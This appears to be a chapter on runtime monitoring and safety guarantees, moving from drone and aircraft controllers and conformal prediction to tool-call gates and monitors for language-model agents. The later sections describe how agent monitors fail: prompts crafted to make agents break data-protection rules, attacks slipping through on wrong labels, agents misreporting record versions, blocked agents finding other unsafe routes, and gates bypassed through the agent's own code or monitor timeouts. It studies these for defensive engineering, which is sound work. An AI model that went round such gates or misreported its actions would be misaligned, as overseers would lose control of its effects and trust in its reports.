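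Suppose a drone has a top speed of 5 metres per second and can brake at 10 metres per second squared, and its decision module runs every 0.2 seconds. The drone can travel 1 metre before the next check, and stopping from full speed takes another 5² / (2 × 10) = 1.25 metres. The advanced controller may therefore keep control as long as every wall is more than 2.25 metres away. This calculation doesn't depend on how the advanced controller works, which is why *SOTER on ROS* (2020) recommends Simplex designs for machine-learned components that are hard to verify in advance.

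Many earlier Simplex systems had no proven way to return control from the safe controller to the main one. SOTER returns it once the drone has reached a smaller region well inside the safe one. In experiments by Desai and colleagues, a standard flight controller repeatedly flew a drone between four points. It flew safely for most of the mission, but at high speed it overshot the corners and crossed into obstacles. A machine-learned controller that followed a figure-of-eight also flew well for long stretches, with a few dangerous ones. A system that switched permanently to the safe controller after the first dangerous stretch would lose most of the performance.

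SOTER also protects each part of the software separately. The drone has one pair of controllers for planning a route, another for following it and a third for landing before the battery runs out. If each pair meets its own requirement, a theorem guarantees that the whole drone meets its requirement.

The guarantee in the case study requires that all obstacles are fixed and known in advance, that there is no wind, and that the programs that estimate the drone's position are accurate within known bounds. If the estimate places a wall 3 metres away when it is 1 metre away, the decision module will switch too late. Accurate estimates are the hardest condition to meet for machines that find their position with a camera and a neural network.

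### An aircraft that steers by camera

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A 24-layer neural network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. A simple controller then steers the aircraft straight, left or right.

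No model checker can analyse the camera, the weather and the network together. Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced all three with a table of error probabilities, which they measured on 11,108 images whose true position and heading were known. They grouped distances into five zones and headings into three. This is the table for headings:

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
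|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.675 | 0.304 | 0.021 |
| Left | 0.043 | 0.957 | 0 |
| Right | 0.377 | 0.107 | 0.516 |

They combined the tables with the controller's rules and a simple model of how the aircraft moves to get a Markov chain. PRISM can then compute the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway (more than 8 metres from the centre line) or turns too far (more than 35 degrees). The size of the chain depends on the number of zones and headings, so using a network with a billion parameters would not make it larger.

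The system also has a run-time guard. A program first searched a separate set of 5,554 images for patterns in the network's internal values that went with large errors. If a new image produces one of these patterns, the system discards the image and takes another. After ten failures in a row, it stops the aircraft. About 82% of images pass.

The accuracies in the next table are measurements on the images. The other rows come from solving the two published chains for an aircraft that starts on the centre line, heading straight. A move is one decision by the controller.

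| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Correct distance zone | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Correct heading | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Leaves the taxiway within three moves | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Turns too far within three moves | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Average number of moves until either error | 46 | 87 |

The guard improves accuracy by only a few percentage points but nearly doubles the time until an error. A closed-loop analysis can show this because one wrong estimate is usually harmless, and the danger to the aircraft comes from several errors pushing it in the same direction.

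The absolute values are not very informative about a real aircraft. In the chain, a centred aircraft that is heading straight turns needlessly on 39% of moves, and each such turn shifts it by a whole zone. The values also depend on the step limit, as did the verdict on the agent that changed between five and six steps. Without a limit, the combined probability of the two errors reaches 1. Comparing the two columns is more informative because both chains simplify the aircraft's movement in the same way.

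Like the pedestrian chain of Badithela and colleagues, this one treats errors as independent from one image to the next. With a rejection rate of 17.9%, the probability of ten rejections in a row is about 3 in 100 million, and Păsăreanu and colleagues take the low probability of stopping as a sign that the guard works well. But if fog causes one rejection, it will probably cause the next nine. Păsăreanu and colleagues do state their assumption that the test images are independent samples from the aircraft's operating conditions and that these conditions don't change.

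The measured probabilities are uncertain, so the study also used a tool called FACT to compute confidence intervals for the final result. FACT finds the lowest and highest results compatible with the counts behind each probability. This was much slower than ordinary model checking. PRISM analysed the guarded chain with a limit of N = 30 in under 0.1 seconds, while FACT could not get beyond N = 4 in two hours.

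Even then, Păsăreanu and colleagues took a shortcut by removing every error that never occurred in the images, such as mistaking an aircraft on the far left for one on the right. The far-left zone had 398 images, so an error that never occurred there could still have a true rate of up to 0.75%. In the one case where they could compare the intervals with and without these errors, the difference was very small.

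### Predictive monitors and conformal prediction

A monitor can warn earlier if it predicts the rest of the run. Signal temporal logic supplies the scale these predictions need. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) explains that this logic gives each run a robustness value, which measures how far the run is from violating the formula. For "stay at least 2 metres from every obstacle", a run whose closest approach is 2.8 metres has a robustness of 0.8, and a run whose closest approach is 1.5 metres has a robustness of −0.5.

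A learned program can predict this value, but its predictions have errors of unknown size. Conformal prediction converts past errors into a safety margin.

1. Record n complete runs and note by how much the program overestimated the robustness of each.
2. Sort these overestimates from smallest to largest and take number k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉ in the list as the margin q.
3. During a new run, raise an alarm if the predicted robustness minus q is below zero.

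The guarantee is

Pr( true robustness ≥ predicted robustness − q ) ≥ 1 − δ

With 99 recorded runs and δ = 0.05, k is 95. If the new run is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning every ordering of the 100 runs is equally likely, its overestimate is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list. It is therefore among the 95 smallest with probability at least 95%. The argument works for any prediction program and any distribution of errors. If the monitor makes many predictions during a run, the engineer can use the largest overestimate from each recorded run, and the guarantee then covers all the predictions in the new run together.

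Exchangeability fails if the recorded runs took place in summer and the new one takes place in snow. It can also fail if the monitor's alarm makes the safe controller take over, because the run then continues in a way that no recorded run did. Engineers should therefore record runs with the monitor switched on.

The 95% is also an average over all runs, most of which are safe. An unsafe run raises no alarm only if the prediction was off by more than q, so at most 5% of all runs can be unsafe without an alarm. But if only 1% of runs are unsafe, a monitor could miss every one of them and still meet the guarantee. To cover rare failures, δ must be well below the failure rate, and δ = 0.001 requires at least 999 recorded runs.

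### 275 million miles

Monitors and proofs would matter less if engineers could simply drive a car until its safety was clear. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how long that would take. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at the time. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a car must, by the rule of three, drive this far without a death:

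n = 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars that drove day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. If one death occurred along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because that precision requires data on nearly 100 deaths.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, has found far fewer injury crashes per mile for its cars than for comparable human drivers. Injury crashes are far more common than deaths, so a clear comparison of injury crash rates takes far fewer miles. The same mileage provides much weaker evidence about deaths, since human drivers would cause only about three deaths in 275 million miles.

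A low crash rate also doesn't rule out other failures. If several driverless cars enter a freeway closed for construction and none hits anything, the crash rate stays the same, although the next such mistake could kill a road worker. The rate is also an average over the roads the cars usually drive, so a closed freeway contributes almost nothing to it.

A language-model agent can accumulate runs much faster than a car accumulates miles, and thousands of copies can run in parallel. But developers replace the underlying model every few months, and it is unclear how far the old model's record applies to the new one. Like the crash rate, an average over ordinary tasks also doesn't show how the system handles rare situations. An agent with a million clean runs may never have encountered an expired approval or a web page with hidden instructions.

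### Limits for an agent's next step

The drone's decision module works because physics limits where the drone can be in 0.2 seconds. An agent that acts through text has no such limit on what it can do in one step. One tool call can take it from reading a support ticket to deleting a database, so there is no measurable distance to danger at which a monitor could switch to a safer controller. The lack of a limit also makes it hard to find valid ranges for the agent's transition probabilities.

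Engineers can set limits outside the model. An agent whose account can only read a database can't delete it, whatever text the model produces. If a payment tool accepts at most 50 euros per call and ten calls per hour, the agent can spend at most 500 euros before someone checks the account an hour later. Like the drone's top speed, these limits restrict what the system can do, and they hold even for prompts that nobody tested. But they apply only to the tools that have them, and don't limit what a customer might do after reading the agent's advice.

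Simplex also needs a safe controller, which for a car is often one that brakes. An agent can stop too, but stopping can't undo an email it has already sent, and stopping halfway through a change to a database may leave the data unusable. Mitsch and Platzer's result on bad commands therefore carries over best. A tool call that a program holds back has had no effect yet, just like a command that hasn't reached the valve.

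Ferrando proves that such a gate prevents every unsafe effect under four conditions:

1. Every effect passes through the gate.
2. The gate handles one action at a time, so its record of past effects is up to date.
3. It rejects every action that would make the sequence of effects unsafe.
4. A rejection, or a failure of the monitor, really does stop the action.

Each condition can fail in an ordinary deployment. An agent that can run its own code may contact a server without using the monitored tool. Two actions that start at the same moment may each be safe alone but unsafe together. Some systems let an action through when the monitor takes too long to respond.

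The gate must also distinguish between actions an agent attempts and actions that take effect. Suppose an agent requests a server restart without approval, the gate blocks it, and the agent then obtains approval and asks again. A monitor for "the agent never requests an unapproved restart" correctly reports a violation forever, because the first request was unapproved. If the gate uses this verdict, it will block the approved restart too. Ferrando recommends a gate that evaluates the current request on the evidence so far, with a separate monitor that keeps the violation on record.

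### What agent monitors catch and block

Tool calls are easy to monitor because they are structured data containing the tool's name and arguments. The agent's reasons are harder to monitor because they don't come in this form, and what the agent writes about them is weak evidence. Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, built a monitor called C-Trace for four rules of European data protection law, such as the rule that marketing requires prior consent. If a user writes "I already consented yesterday", the monitor still blocks the marketing email, because only consent recorded by the application counts.

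Kahani and colleagues tested it on agents for retail, customer support, healthcare and banking, with prompts designed to make the agents break the rules. A separate program labels each message with the types of personal data it contains. When the labels were all correct, no attack succeeded. When the researchers added errors at a rate of 10% per type of data, up to 12% of attacks succeeded and the false-alarm rate rose to as much as 16%. The rules had not changed, so the wrong labels caused all of these failures. The perfect score is also less impressive than it sounds, because the test for a successful attack checks nearly the same thing as the rule, for example whether a marketing email went out without recorded consent.

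Like ModelPlex, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, monitor an assumption rather than a property. An agent reads a record, plans an action and carries it out a moment later, but someone else may change the record in between. They tested 16 operations on a PostgreSQL database, such as restarting a job or granting access, and made a change just before each write. Some changes, such as withdrawing an approval, made the action unsafe, while others, such as adding an entry to an audit log, were harmless.

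| The guard blocks a write if | Harmless changes that led to a block | Unsafe writes | Actions completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| anything in the database has changed | 100% | 0 | 29.0% |
| the record has changed | 80% | 0 | 38.1% |
| the record no longer meets the listed conditions | 0% | 0 | 74.4% |

Without a guard, 45.5% of writes were unsafe. The zeros for the guard with listed conditions apply only to dangers on its list. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that the conditions did not cover, and the guard missed all five. ModelPlex derives its conditions from a proof, so its list contains everything the proof needs, whereas for an agent somebody has to think of each condition.

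The experiment also shows that a guard is less reliable when it depends on the agent's own account. The guard that compares versions of a record needs the number of the version the agent read. No unsafe write got through when the database software kept track of this number, but 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes when the guard took it from the agent's request. One small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had been shown in 43.7% of its requests, and its rate of unsafe writes was 14.7%.

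General rules are harder to get right than rules for 16 known operations. Zheng and colleagues cite another study in which general monitoring rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks on a GPT-4o agent in the AgentDojo benchmark, but also 29.3% of harmless runs. If one run in 100 were an attack, only about one alarm in 42 would be correct, and a person reviewing the alarms would probably soon stop reading them carefully.

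Blocking unsafe actions doesn't ensure that the task ends well. Dantas and colleagues consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety rules on agents, but find that its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a run. They highlight a study on the customer-service benchmark τ-bench in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Nobody has replicated this result yet. A monitor for agents therefore has to anticipate other routes to the same unsafe outcome, which a monitor for cars can ignore because a blocked car doesn't look for them.

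ModelPlex also suggests using monitors to check whether a learned chain still describes the agent. This is slower than checking a water tank, where a single reading of 96 litres contradicts the model. One leak of confidential records doesn't contradict a chain that gives leaks a probability of 4%, so the monitor has to collect evidence over many runs, for instance with a sequential probability ratio test. Suppose an update raises the customer-records agent's leak rate from 4% to 8% of visits to confidential records. With error rates of 5%, the test needs an average of about 160 such visits, or around 500 runs, to detect the change, and by then the agent has leaked records about 13 times.
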